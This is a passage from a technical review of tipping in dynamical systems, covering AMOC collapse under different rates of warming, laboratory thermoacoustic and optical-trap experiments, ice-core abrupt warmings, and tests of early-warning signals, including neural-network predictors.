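Between the first and last 50 years of the slow run, the density of Atlantic water fell by about 0.90 kilograms per cubic metre at a depth of 20 metres, 0.65 at 500 metres and 0.25 at 3,000 metres. The density of the southward flow fell roughly in step with that of the northern surface, so surface water could still sink into it. In the faster runs, the surface between 40°N and 65°N became lighter much sooner than the interior. The surface water then stayed on top of the denser water and no longer supplied the deep current.

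In the faster runs, the AMOC first weakened because the ocean surface lost less heat to the air. The supply of fresh water at the surface fell slightly during this stage, so it did not cause the weakening. Once the AMOC was weak enough, the salt-advection feedback took over and fresh water built up in the top 1,000 metres. Van Westen and colleagues date the start of the collapse to when the northern surface, averaged over 11 years, switches from losing buoyancy to gaining it. The AMOC was still at about 9 Sv at that point in both runs.

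Slow warming gives other processes time to counteract the collapse of the AMOC. A warmer Atlantic loses more water to evaporation, which leaves it saltier. Sea ice also retreats, so less of it drifts south and melts in the sinking region, and more of the ocean surface can lose heat to the air. The extra salt sinks with the northern water and leaves the Atlantic at depth, which weakens the salt-advection feedback. This last step takes centuries because the salty water has to travel the length of the ocean. Warming can weaken the AMOC within years or decades, so when CO2 rises fast, the AMOC weakens before the salt export can help stabilize it.

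### How far the result can be trusted

The most contestable part of the design is the 0.45 Sv of added fresh water. The fold near 0.5 Sv is about 65 times the present melt rate of the Greenland ice sheet. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, cites an estimate that Greenland's meltwater would peak at 0.16 Sv even if the ice sheet melted completely under high emissions. Van Westen and colleagues use the 0.45 Sv to correct a bias rather than to forecast melting, because without it the AMOC in CESM is harder to collapse than they think the real one is. The review *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points* also reports that errors in how early climate models moved fresh water made their AMOC too stable, and that newer models have reduced these errors only somewhat.

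A correction is reasonable, but its size affects the result. Under the moderate-emissions scenario RCP4.5, the AMOC in CESM collapses with 0.45 Sv of hosing but not with 0.18 Sv. Under the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, it collapses with either amount, starting at 2.78°C of warming with 0.45 Sv and at 4.15°C with 0.18 Sv. The CO2 ramps used only 0.45 Sv, so the 2°C figure applies to that amount of hosing, and the critical rate must also depend on the amount used.

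The correction also weakens the starting circulation to about 13 Sv, and sea ice then spreads so far south that deep mixing stops in the Labrador Sea, west of Greenland. In the slow run the ice later retreated, mixing resumed there around year 770, and the AMOC gained about 3 Sv. Van Westen and colleagues expect such a gain only where retreating ice opens new sinking regions, so part of the AMOC's strength in the slow run may be an artefact of the extensive initial sea ice. The main result does not depend on this gain, because by year 700, before mixing resumed, the slow run had already warmed by about 2.5°C without a collapse.

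A second weakness is that the team ran each ramp only once. If speed made no difference and every run had the same chance of collapsing, the probability that both faster runs would collapse and the slow one survive would be at most about 15%, reached when that chance is two thirds. The three outcomes alone therefore cannot rule out luck. Luck is unlikely, however, because the slow run lasted five times as long as the middle one and ten times as long as the fastest, which gave random variability far more time to cause a collapse. The surface and interior densities also diverged in the faster runs, as the explanation requires. Repeated runs would still be needed to find the critical rate, particularly if the threshold is as irregular as the one in Lohmann and Ditlevsen's model.

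It is also unclear whether the collapse is permanent. The ramp runs ended 211 and 97 years after the collapses began, while CO2 was still rising. In the RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 runs, the team held greenhouse gases constant from 2100 to 2500. The AMOC was very weak for the last 300 years, but they avoid the term "tipping point" because it might recover later. If it did recover under constant CO2, the event would be reversible R-tipping, though after three centuries the distinction would matter little to people in Europe.

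The rate result comes from one comprehensive model, though others support it indirectly. Under a low-emissions scenario, most of them show a saltier deep current leaving the Atlantic, as the stabilising mechanism predicts, but the signal is weak and one model shows the opposite. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports a different outcome in another state-of-the-art model. Under strong warming, the model's AMOC weakened substantially, and plausible high-end meltwater from Greenland weakened it further, but the changes up to 2300 were neither abrupt nor irreversible over centuries. This could be because the model's AMOC is too stable or because the real ocean is not close to collapse.

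### Forcing that depends on the ocean's state

The basic theory of R-tipping assumes that the system cannot affect its forcing. This assumption only partly fits the AMOC. CO2 is imposed from outside in these simulations, but the fresh water that reaches the ocean surface depends on evaporation and sea ice, which depend on the ocean's temperature. Van Westen and colleagues explore the consequences with a five-box model of the Atlantic.

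In this model, the fold lies at 0.486 Sv of freshwater forcing when there is no warming, and at 0.342 Sv when the air over the northern Atlantic is 5°C warmer. If the freshwater forcing is fixed at 0.40 Sv, the strong circulation exists before the warming but not after it. The AMOC then collapses however slowly the air warms, which is plain B-tipping. But that contradicts the slow CESM run, in which the AMOC survived. They therefore let the freshwater forcing fall as the northern ocean warms:

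E = 0.40 − γ·ΔT

Here ΔT is the warming of the northern ocean and γ is the reduction in fresh water per degree of that warming. They set γ to 0.0325 Sv per degree, a little less than half the value they measured in the slow CESM run.

When the air warms by 0.01°C a year, the ocean has time to warm too. It eventually warms by 3.04°C, which cuts the freshwater forcing to 0.30 Sv, below the new fold at 0.342 Sv, so the strong circulation survives. When the air warms by 0.05°C a year, its warming reaches 5°C within a century, and the fold falls faster than the freshwater forcing. At that point, the ocean must have warmed by about 1.8°C for the forcing to be below the fold. It does not warm that much in time, so the circulation collapses.

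Whether this collapse is R-tipping depends on which variables are held fixed in the frozen system. If only the air temperature is held fixed, the fresh water adjusts along with the ocean, and a strong stable state exists at every temperature up to 5°C. No bifurcation occurs, so the collapse is R-tipping. If the freshwater forcing is also held at its current value, the strong state doesn't exist for part of the fast run, and the same collapse looks like B-tipping. Van Westen and colleagues classify it as R-tipping but call the case "more complex than the classical setting". Their choice is sensible because they impose only the air temperature from outside.

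Even so, the mechanism is closer to the compost bomb, with fresh water taking the place of soil carbon, than to a system failing to follow a stable state that persists but moves too fast. In both cases, a slow process protects the system, but fast warming happens too quickly for that process to keep up.

The box model cannot establish what happens in CESM. The link between temperature and fresh water was added to it because the slow CESM run suggested one was needed, so its agreement with CESM is not independent confirmation. The link also represents only one of the stabilising processes. Nobody yet knows whether the AMOC in CESM would reach a bifurcation if CO2 rose very slowly to still higher levels. Finding out would require more of the very long simulations that made the first hosing experiment take so much computing time.

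### When a faster change is safer

Soons and colleagues reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that a higher forcing rate can *prevent* an AMOC collapse. They use a closely related five-box model but give it a forcing that comes back down:

E(t) = E₀ + (ΔE + ε)/cosh(rt)

The freshwater forcing is a smooth pulse that starts at E₀ = 0.336 Sv, which is ΔE = 0.15 Sv below the fold, and peaks ε beyond it. The parameter r sets the pulse's speed. When the peak is 0.15 Sv beyond the fold, the AMOC collapses under slow pulses but not fast ones.

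Part of the explanation is the subtropical gyre, a horizontal, wind-driven circulation that also carries salt north. The amount it carries is proportional to the difference in salinity between the tropics and the north. A fast pulse freshens the northern water quickly, so the gyre delivers extra salt early and the AMOC can recover. During a slow pulse the difference builds up gradually, and the weakening AMOC makes the north saltier for a while by carrying away some of the freshened water. The gyre then responds strongly only after it is too late for the AMOC to recover.

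But a faster pulse of this shape also adds less fresh water. The total is π(ΔE + ε)/r, so doubling the speed halves both the volume and the time spent beyond the fold. When Alkhayuon and colleagues compared pulses of equal volume in their own box model, they found that a short, intense pulse could cause a collapse when a longer, weaker one did not, because the longer pulse gave the circulation time to flush the fresh water out of the north.

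These results are compatible with the CESM experiment because the forcings have different shapes. In the CESM experiment, CO2 rises and does not return, so a slow ramp gives the stabilising processes time to act. The pulses used by Soons and colleagues cross a fold and come back, and a slow pulse stays beyond the fold for too long, as in the simple model of Ritchie and colleagues.

### Runs that diverge by chance

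Weather and ocean eddies also disturb the AMOC, and the sequence of disturbances differs between any two simulations, even with the same forcing. In 2023 Romanou and colleagues ran the NASA-GISS climate model ten times under one moderate emissions scenario. According to Esclapez and colleagues, two of the ten runs showed a sustained AMOC collapse. Because the forcing was identical, the difference came from the model's internal variability.

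The 20% figure comes from only ten runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's own probability of tipping is about 3% to 56%. The result also applies to a climate that greenhouse gases are changing, so it does not show that random variability would be enough to cause tipping in a steady climate.

Chapman, Ashwin and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying risk of a noise-induced AMOC collapse*, studied steady forcing. They measured how much the average salinity of the northern and tropical Atlantic varied from decade to decade in 300 years of data from each of four climate models run under pre-industrial conditions. They then added noise of matching strength to Alkhayuon and colleagues' three-box model. For each combination of noise and hosing, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 years each and counted a run as collapsed if the AMOC averaged less than 5 Sv over any decade.

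In one of the climate models, HadGEM3-GC3.1-MM, the AMOC has an average strength of 15.3 Sv, and its ten-year averages have a standard deviation of 0.39 Sv. A collapse would be a drop of more than 26 standard deviations. If the fluctuations followed a bell curve, that would effectively never happen in the lifetime of the Earth. Fluctuations in a system with two stable states need not follow a bell curve, so Chapman and colleagues needed the box model. In that model, a collapse without hosing was also very unlikely unless the noise was much stronger than in any of the climate models.

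When the team applied a steady hosing of 0.1 Sv, well below the bifurcation, for 1,000 years, some runs did collapse under ten times the HadGEM3-GC3.1-MM noise, and the timing depended only on the noise. They also applied 0.3 Sv, which is beyond the bifurcation, for 70 years. The AMOC recovered every time without noise, but with five times the estimated noise it collapsed in about 14% of runs. When the same hosing lasted 100 years, the AMOC always collapsed without noise, but strong noise reduced the risk by sometimes pushing the circulation back towards recovery. One run recovered about a century after the hosing had ended.

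The result without hosing is reassuring only if the estimated noise is realistic. The fitted noise in the northern Atlantic differs by a factor of about seven between the four climate models, and escape times are extremely sensitive to noise strength. The models also seem to underestimate the fluctuations. The year-to-year variance of the AMOC is 0.71 Sv² in HadGEM3-GC3.1-MM and 3.0 Sv² in direct measurements, so the real fluctuations are about twice as large. Doubling the noise is still far from multiplying it by five or ten, but the gap between models and measurements may be wider for the slow fluctuations that matter most here, and the direct record is only about two decades long. Chapman and colleagues also took the box model's settings from climate models of a kind that may make the AMOC too stable. If the real AMOC is closer to its bifurcation, a collapse would require less noise than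 they estimate.

### Simulating rare collapses

A three-box model can simulate a million years, but a full climate model would take too much computing time. Estimating a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value would require almost 10,000 independent runs. Rare-event algorithms, such as the splitting method that Esclapez and colleagues use, need far fewer.

Cini and colleagues (2024) applied another of these algorithms, GKTL, to AMOC collapse in a climate model of intermediate complexity. Other researchers had used it to generate extreme heatwaves. Esclapez and colleagues note that GKTL needs less computing than splitting, but that splitting is particularly suited to estimating probabilities.

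Jacques-Dumas, van Westen and Dijkstra (2024), in *Estimation of AMOC transition probabilities using a machine learning based rare-event algorithm*, trained a machine-learning model to supply the score that splitting depends on. They began with noise and freshwater forcing so strong that the AMOC in their box model was certain to shut down. They then weakened both in small steps, starting each step from the score learned in the previous one. Each estimate used 1,000 runs and discarded the ten least promising at a time. The probabilities agreed well with those from a hand-made score down to about one in a million, but below that about a third of the estimates disagreed.

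Jacques-Dumas and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of AMOC collapse. In the first, a burst of fresh water stops the sinking in the north before the deep ocean has reacted. This takes about 100 years, and the AMOC may then recover. In the second, the circulation in the south also reverses and the whole ocean settles into its other stable state, which takes about 1,000 years. Chapman and colleagues count both as collapse, because their criterion is a single decade below 5 Sv. A probability of collapse is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of collapse and a time limit.

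The case closest to the real AMOC combines noise with a forcing that rises over time. Esclapez and colleagues set up this case in their simplified ocean model. Without noise, the AMOC collapsed when they ramped the hosing past 0.612 in the model's units within a fixed time. They then kept the ramp at or below 0.6, where the noise-free circulation always survives, and used the splitting method to estimate how often noise would make it collapse. Applying the same approach to CESM could replace the single critical rate, between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year, with a probability of collapse at each rate.

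## Laboratory experiments and records of past climate

In the laboratory, an experimenter can repeat the same change on the same apparatus many times and vary only its speed. For such an experiment to show R-tipping, the slow and fast runs must end at the same setting, and neither may cross a bifurcation on the way.

### A tube that starts to roar

The best-studied apparatus is the horizontal Rijke tube, a metre-long duct with air flowing through an electrically heated wire mesh. Sound waves in the duct change how fast the mesh heats the air, and these changes in heating amplify the sound. With enough heating power, this feedback produces a loud, steady tone.

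If the power rises slowly, the tube stays quiet up to a subcritical Hopf bifurcation and then jumps to full volume. If the power then falls, the tone persists until the power reaches a lower level, the fold. Between these two levels, silence and full volume are both stable. An unstable oscillation of intermediate loudness separates them, so quieter sounds die away and louder ones grow.

Tony, Subarna and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, worked in this range, using a tube with its Hopf point at about 828 watts and its fold about 21% lower. They held the power at 716 watts and used loudspeakers to start a sound that would die away at that setting. Then they switched the loudspeakers off and immediately raised the power to 770 watts, still 7% below the Hopf point, in about 0.3 seconds. The sound faded at first,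 then grew into the full tone. They repeated the rise at different speeds and found a critical rate, which was lower when the initial sound was closer to the unstable oscillation.

The Hopf point varied between experiments, with a standard deviation of 31 watts, so a margin of 58 watts is not large. But when the team raised the power without the loudspeakers, the tube stayed quiet, which is better evidence than the margin that the ramp had not crossed the bifurcation.

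Tony and colleagues explain the result with a standard equation for the loudness r of the oscillation:

dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵

μ is the heater power, with the Hopf point at μ = 0. At μ = −0.2, the unstable oscillation has amplitude r = 0.53. This is the threshold for growth, so a sound that starts at 0.4 dies away. At μ = −0.05, the threshold is only 0.23, and a sound of 0.4 would grow. As μ rises, the sound dies away only if it fades fast enough to stay below the falling threshold. It does so when μ rises at 0.003 per unit of time, but not at 0.02. The critical rate is about 0.013.

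Unlike the sliding valley, this system has no moving equilibrium to lag behind, because the quiet state is r = 0 at every power. Instead, the hilltop closes in on a ball that is already partway up the slope. In this equation, a tube that began in complete silence would not tip, however fast the power changed, unless the power reached the Hopf point. Tony and colleagues therefore call the effect *preconditioned* R-tipping. The experiment shows that speed can decide the outcome without a bifurcation, but only for a system that something else has just disturbed.

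Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith (2026), in *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, removed the loudspeakers. In their tube, the Hopf point was at 2.26 ± 0.04 volts and the fold at 2.08 ± 0.04 volts. When they raised the heater voltage to 2.16 volts at a steady 3 millivolts per second, which took 12 minutes, the tube stayed quiet in all ten trials. A jump from 0.50 to 2.16 volts within 0.3 milliseconds set off the tone in all ten trials, and the pressure fluctuations grew from 4 to 300 pascals.

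Noise is an unlikely cause, because the tube stayed quiet after the slow rise to the same voltage. In the tests that located the Hopf point, the tube also usually stayed quiet well past 2.16 volts, even though the team waited four minutes at each voltage.

Sreelatha and colleagues class the event as shock-induced tipping, which they describe as the limit of R-tipping for an infinitely fast change. It also fits the condition for threshold instability. The quiet state includes the temperature of the mesh, which rises with the voltage, so the equilibrium moves. After a voltage jump lasting 0.3 milliseconds, the mesh is still cool, and the tube goes to the other attractor. The old equilibrium therefore lies beyond the threshold for the new voltage. The argument of Wieczorek and colleagues implies that the outcome must switch at some speed between the slow rise and the jump.

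The experiment barely narrows down that speed, because the jump was almost two million times as fast as the steady rise. The evidence for the role of the mesh temperature also comes from a model, since thermocouples respond too slowly to measure that temperature. In the model, the tube tips whenever the mesh passes a critical temperature, and a jump to a voltage further below the Hopf point must be more violent to cause tipping.

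In *Tipping in complex systems under fast variations of parameters*, Pavithran, Midhun and Sujith report an intermediate case in which a continuous change tips a turbulent thermoacoustic system only above a critical rate. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the effect of speed is not just a product of simplified equations. But they all come from one kind of apparatus and overlapping teams, so they cannot show how common R-tipping is in other systems.

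### Late switching at a bifurcation

Many experiments described as rate-dependent show a *delayed bifurcation*, which is a form of B-tipping, rather than R-tipping. The forcing crosses a bifurcation and the old state loses stability, but the system takes time to leave it, so a faster ramp moves the switch to a later value of the forcing. A slow ramp to the same endpoint also tips the system, whereas in R-tipping a slow enough ramp does not.

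A simple calculation explains the delay. Suppose a small sound grows or shrinks at a rate that rises steadily from −5 to +5 per second. The sound fades until the rate reaches zero, which is the bifurcation, and then starts to grow. It regains its original loudness when the rate reaches +5, because the growth has then offset all the earlier fading. A slower ramp allows more growth but also more fading, so the sound still regains its original loudness at +5.

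Noise shortens the delay by keeping the sound from fading below a certain level. The sound then starts growing from that level near the bifurcation, and the extra forcing needed to reach a given loudness is roughly proportional to the square root of the ramp speed. If the ramp is four times as fast, the switch happens about twice as far beyond the bifurcation, but it takes about half as long after the bifurcation is crossed.

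Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, measured a delayed transition in a small gas burner. They raised the fuel-air ratio across the Hopf point over 4 seconds, held it for 10, lowered it over 4 and held it for another 10, repeating the cycle 100 times. As the ratio rose, the burner stayed quiet at settings where it roared part of the time under steady conditions. As the ratio fell, the burner kept roaring at settings where it would have been quiet part of the time if the ratio were held steady.

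The experiment used only one ramp speed, so the effect of speed comes from the team's model. In that model, if a controller reverses the ramp once the sound becomes dangerous, a ramp five times as fast leaves the burner in the danger zone for twice as long and releases nine times as much acoustic energy. A delayed bifurcation can therefore be dangerous even though ramp speed affects only the timing of the tipping.

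| Experiment | State at the start | Slow change | Fast change | Bifurcation crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony and colleagues | sound fading | stays quiet | roars | no |
| Sreelatha and colleagues | quiet | stays quiet | roars | no |
| Bonciolini and colleagues | quiet | roars | roars, but at a later setting | yes |

Lasers also switch late. Lippi, Mandel and colleagues (2004) swept a semiconductor laser through the threshold at which it begins to emit laser light. They explain that the upward and downward paths differ even when the sweep is slow, because the laser recovers more slowly near the threshold. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, measured this slowing in another laser and studied how noise and a changing parameter affect it. Both experiments cross a bifurcation, so neither tests R-tipping.

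The terms for R-tipping and late switching can be confused. The review *Rijke tube* (2022) credits Tony and colleagues with the first study of R-tipping in this apparatus, but it also calls late switching "R-tipping delay". Bonciolini and colleagues prefer "rate-delayed tipping" for late switching, a term that distinguishes it from R-tipping.

Noise can make the distinction hard to see. Unni, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, in *Interplay between random fluctuations and rate dependent phenomena* (2019), found that ramping the heater power often delayed the tone, but the timing varied greatly between runs. If the sound fades to the level of the background noise before the heater power crosses the threshold, noise determines when the tube tips, and the speed of the ramp has no effect.

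### A particle between two laser beams

The burner also shows N-tipping on its own. At constant, intermediate fuel-air ratios, turbulence makes it switch back and forth between quiet and roaring. This confirms that noise can move a real system between two states, but testing Kramers' formula for the average escape time requires a potential landscape that the experimenter can measure.

*Activated escape of periodically driven systems* (Dykman, Golding and colleagues, 2001) describes such a test, which members of the team first published in 1999. They suspended a glass bead 0.6 micrometres across in liquid and focused two laser beams on it, a fraction of a micrometre apart. Each beam attracts the bead, so together they form a double well. The noise comes from the molecules of the liquid, which strike the bead with a vast number of tiny, independent kicks, as the formula requires.

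The team first recorded where the bead spent its time. It visits high parts of the landscape exponentially less often than low parts, so its positions reveal the landscape in all three dimensions, including the barrier and the curvatures that the formula needs. They then measured how long the bead took on average to switch wells and compared this with the prediction. They repeated the comparison over a wide range of escape rates by changing the brightness of the beams, which raised or lowered the barrier. Measured and predicted rates agreed closely, with no adjustable numbers in the formula. Where the bead spends its time does not determine how quickly it moves, so the measured rates were an independent test of the formula.

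The bead in liquid has practically no momentum, like the ball in syrup. Rondin, Gieseler and colleagues (2017), in *Direct Measurement of Kramers’ Turnover with a Levitated Nanoparticle*, tested what happens when friction is weak. They trapped a smaller glass particle, 68 nanometres in radius, in thin gas and varied the friction about a hundredfold by adjusting the gas pressure between 200 and 20,000 pascals.

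Kramers had predicted that the escape rate would be highest at intermediate friction. With strong friction, the particle crosses the hilltop slowly. With weak friction, it moves freely but exchanges little energy with the gas, so it takes a long time to gain enough to escape. Rondin and colleagues found this peak, and their measurements agreed with the full theory to within 20%. The simple formula, which ignores momentum, would have failed at low pressure.

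Another optical-trap experiment measured noise-driven escape while the forcing changed. Dykman, Golding and colleagues (2002), in *Universality in escape from a modulated potential well*, slowly shook the landscape back and forth, with increasing strength, towards the point where a well would vanish. The logarithm of the escape rate varied with the remaining distance to that point raised to the power 1.5, in agreement with the theoretical value of 3/2. As a ramp approaches the critical rate, the barrier for a ball that lags behind a sliding valley shrinks with the same power, since in both cases a valley floor and a hilltop are about to merge.

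These experiments leave little doubt that the mathematics of escape is correct under the conditions it assumes, but they don't make estimates of escape times for the climate reliable. In a trap, the temperature of the liquid or gas sets the strength of the noise, whereas climate researchers have to estimate both the noise and the landscape.

### Abrupt warmings in Greenland ice

The Dansgaard–Oeschger events are the best-known natural candidates for N-tipping. Greenland ice cores, which record past temperature in their ratio of heavy to light oxygen, show that Greenland warmed abruptly about 25 times during the last ice age, typically by 5 to 16°C within a few decades. After each warming, the climate cooled gradually for centuries or millennia, often with a faster drop at the end.

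Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued in 2010 that noise caused these jumps. If a bifurcation had been approaching, the climate's existing state would have become less stable, and the temperature should have fluctuated more widely and recovered more slowly from each fluctuation. They required both signs because stronger noise alone can widen the fluctuations. They found neither trend before the warmings in a detailed ice-core record, and concluded that the climate had jumped between states that were both still stable.

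Their evidence counts against a slow, steady approach to a bifurcation, but it is consistent with R-tipping as well as with noise, since R-tipping need not produce these signs either. The climate may also have been close enough to a fold for ordinary noise to push it out of its state, in which case both the nearby fold and the noise contributed.

Later analyses also questioned whether the warning signs were absent. Martin Rypdal in 2016 and Niklas Boers in 2018 separated the faster fluctuations in the ice-core records from the slower variations that can hide them, and found significant increases before several of the warmings. These results weaken the claim that the events came without warning, but they do not establish a bifurcation before every event. Searching several frequency ranges also raises the chance of finding a signal by accident.

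A third explanation is that the cold and warm periods are phases of one internal oscillation, which requires neither external forcing nor a chance run of noise. In 2014 Richard Peltier and Guido Vettoretti obtained repeated warmings in a detailed climate model under constant ice-age conditions, as salt slowly built up and drained away in the Atlantic. Whether a single warming counts as B-tipping depends on whether the analyst treats salt as a forcing or as part of the system. If the slow change in salt is a forcing, each jump can look like a fold with warning signs before it, whereas if salt is part of the system, the attractor is the whole cycle and the climate never leaves it.

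The spacing of the events can rule out a strictly periodic cycle, but it cannot reliably distinguish random escape from an irregular oscillation. Under steady noise, the standard deviation of the waiting times equals their mean, while a strictly periodic cycle has a standard deviation of zero. With 25 waiting times, the measured ratio of standard deviation to mean is typically off by about 0.2, so an irregular oscillation with a true ratio of 0.7 could easily be mistaken for random escape.

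The small number of events also makes warning signs hard to interpret. Suppose a test gives a false alarm before 5% of jumps, and three of the 25 warmings show a signal. If no warming came from a bifurcation, there would still be at least three false alarms about 13% of the time. But if every warming came from a bifurcation and the test detected only 15% of them, we would expect three or four signals, so the count is consistent with both explanations. A test that weak is plausible, because some of the cold periods were short and the ice blurs the fastest fluctuations.

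The 25 warmings are also not repeats of one experiment. Ice sheets, greenhouse gases and the distribution of sunlight all changed during the ice age, so the barrier, the noise and even the mechanism may have differed from one event to the next. Bonciolini and colleagues could put their burner through 100 identical cycles and compare the results with steady conditions, but the ice records a single sequence of events that no one can rerun with slower forcing or less noise. Longer records from elsewhere could add events, but more measurements of the same warmings in Greenland would mainly improve our knowledge of those 25.

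## Tests of warning signals

Most attempts to predict tipping rely on *critical slowing down*, the slower recovery from disturbances that precedes a bifurcation. The dispute over the Dansgaard–Oeschger warmings centred on whether this slowing preceded them. Critical slowing down has a sound mathematical basis as a warning of B-tipping, but it is unreliable for N-tipping and R-tipping. Newer methods do better in simulations, mostly because they use information that forecasters rarely have.

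### Why fluctuations grow before a bifurcation

Close to a valley floor, the ball's distance x from the floor follows

dx = −kx dt + σdW

where k is again the recovery rate and σ the noise strength, and the variance of x is σ²/(2k). The effect of a single kick shrinks to e^(−kt) of its original size after a time t, so the *autocorrelation*, meaning the correlation between two measurements a time Δt apart, is exp(−kΔt).

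The variance and autocorrelation both rise as k falls. If k drops from 1 to 0.25 and the noise stays the same, the variance quadruples, and the autocorrelation for measurements one time unit apart goes from 0.37 to 0.78. Stronger noise alone would leave the autocorrelation unchanged.

An analyst can also use the trend to estimate when a bifurcation will occur. Near a fold, k² falls linearly if the forcing changes steadily, so the analyst can extend the line to zero to estimate when the valley should vanish. Near a Hopf bifurcation, k itself falls linearly, so the analyst must know which type of bifurcation is coming to choose between extrapolating k² and k.

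These estimates need long records. Analysts usually calculate the variance in a window that slides along the data, and a window 50 recovery times long gives the variance only to within about 20%. For a system with a recovery time of ten years, that window is 500 years long.

In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list four conditions for the method to work. The system must be drifting slowly towards a bifurcation, the noise must be weak and simple, the data must be good and frequent enough, and the system must be close enough to the bifurcation for the standard formulas to apply. They add that it is often unclear how to check these conditions. Even for B-tipping, extending the trend fails if the forcing later reverses, or if a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover.

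Warning signals also depend on which variable is measured. Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, simulated Stommel's two-box ocean model with noise as it approached a fold, an ordinary case of B-tipping. The variance of the circulation strength, T − S, doubled before the collapse, and that of T + S rose much more. The variance of 2T − S hardly changed, so measuring it alone would have given no warning. As the fold approaches, noise pushes the system mainly towards the edge state, so a variable shows strong slowing only if it changes along that direction.

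### Tipping without a loss of stability

In N-tipping at constant k, every term in both formulas stays constant. In the double well at σ = 0.3, the variance near the valley floor stays at about 0.0225 during the long wait, and the final climb is so short that it barely affects the variance over a long window before the ball escapes. Any trend before the climb is due to chance.

R-tipping is less clear-cut. In the linear equation, a steadily sliding valley makes the ball lag but leaves k unchanged. The variance and autocorrelation of the fluctuations therefore stay the same, and the system can tip without a trend in either.

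On a real hillside, the lag does change the recovery rate. In the worked example with μ = 1, a ball that trails a valley moving at speed v recovers from small kicks at a rate of 2√(1 − v), which is 2 when the valley is at rest and 0.63 at v = 0.9. The indicators can therefore rise before R-tipping, but the lag takes time to build up, and the fluctuations then take more time to grow.

Ritchie and Sieber measured this delay for their ramp at 94% of the critical rate. Before the ramp, the variance was 0.004 and the autocorrelation between measurements 0.01 time units apart was 0.98. When the forcing was rising fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to increase, and the variance increased noticeably only afterwards. Escapes peaked later still, so Ritchie and Sieber concluded that the indicators could give some forewarning.

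That conclusion depends on what counts as tipping. Under weak noise, the most likely escape path crosses the true threshold before that peak, about two recovery times after the fastest rise. By then the forcing has completed about 98% of its rise, so halting it then would have almost no effect. The delay would also be longer in practice, because Ritchie and Sieber calculated the indicators from the full distribution of possible positions, whereas an observer has only one record and must wait for the sliding window to fill with new data.

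A late rise might still be useful if it occurred only in systems about to tip. *Deep Learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (Huang, Bathiany and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the same model, ramp and noise, comparing 60,000 runs that tipped with 60,000 that did not. The autocorrelation was indistinguishable between the two groups, and the variance rose in both. Two other models, an oscillating system and the compost bomb, gave the same result. The rise shows that a fast change has displaced the system, but not whether the system will recover.

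Rodal, Krumscheid and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models*, tried a broader measure of memory. They fitted statistical models of varying complexity to each stretch of data and measured how much better the best one fitted than a model that uses only the previous value. In the three-box ocean model, this indicator responded to B-, N- and R-tipping. This is a weaker result than separating runs that tip from runs that recover, which variance and autocorrelation failed to do.

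### Records chosen because they tipped

Many tests of warning signals use past collapses, which can create false signals. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that tipped purely by chance. Ritchie and Sieber report that the usual indicators gave more false alarms in these simulations. The series of random disturbances that pushes a system out of its stable state resembles the large, slow fluctuations that critical slowing down produces. Selecting the runs that tipped therefore selects those most likely to show a false warning.

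Boettiger and Hastings compared the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given guilt with the probability of guilt given the evidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a bifurcation, and a test raises an alarm for 80% of these lakes and for 10% of the others. The test produces 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm is right only about 30% of the time. Studying only lakes that collapsed would reveal the 80%, but not the 10% or the share of lakes approaching a bifurcation.

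Du Plessis and colleagues therefore call for tests on both systems that tipped and systems that did not. They also argue that a prediction needs a deadline. A forecast that a system will tip at some unspecified time can never be proved wrong, so nobody can measure its error rate.

### Predictors that learn from simulations

Variance and autocorrelation could not separate the two groups, but Huang and colleagues found other differences, such as in the distribution of values shortly before tipping. They trained neural networks to recognise these differences on 108,000 simulated records and tested them on another 12,000. Each network handled one lead time, the fixed interval between the end of the record and tipping.

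In the sliding-valley model, the networks' accuracy rose from 60% at 100 time steps before tipping to 95% at 10 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Each step was 0.01 time units, so 100 steps is twice the system's recovery time and 10 steps is a fifth of it. Networks trained at one ramp speed also worked well at other speeds in the sliding valley and the compost bomb, but in the oscillating system they worked mainly at speeds close to the training speed. Stronger noise made tipping harder to predict.

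The study shows that records contain useful information beyond the standard indicators, but its accuracy figures overstate what a forecaster could achieve. Huang and colleagues cut every record at a known interval before tipping, which they acknowledge a real forecaster would not know. They also defined tipping as the moment when a run left the range covered by all the runs that did not tip. Many runs had probably crossed the true threshold before that, which would make the last and most accurate predictions too late to act on.

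A later model, TipPFN, was trained only on bifurcations. In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) generated about a million training tasks by embedding three standard bifurcations in random networks of interacting variables. TipPFN estimates how far a system is from tipping, using either one record alone or that record plus example runs of the same system labelled with their distance from tipping.

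The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen run that tips receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen run that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each value is an average over several lead times.

| System | Trend in variance | Huang and colleagues' network | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold (B-tipping) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
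| Saddle-node model (R-tipping) | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Oscillating system (R-tipping) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Compost bomb (R-tipping) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| AMOC box model (R-tipping) | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.91 |

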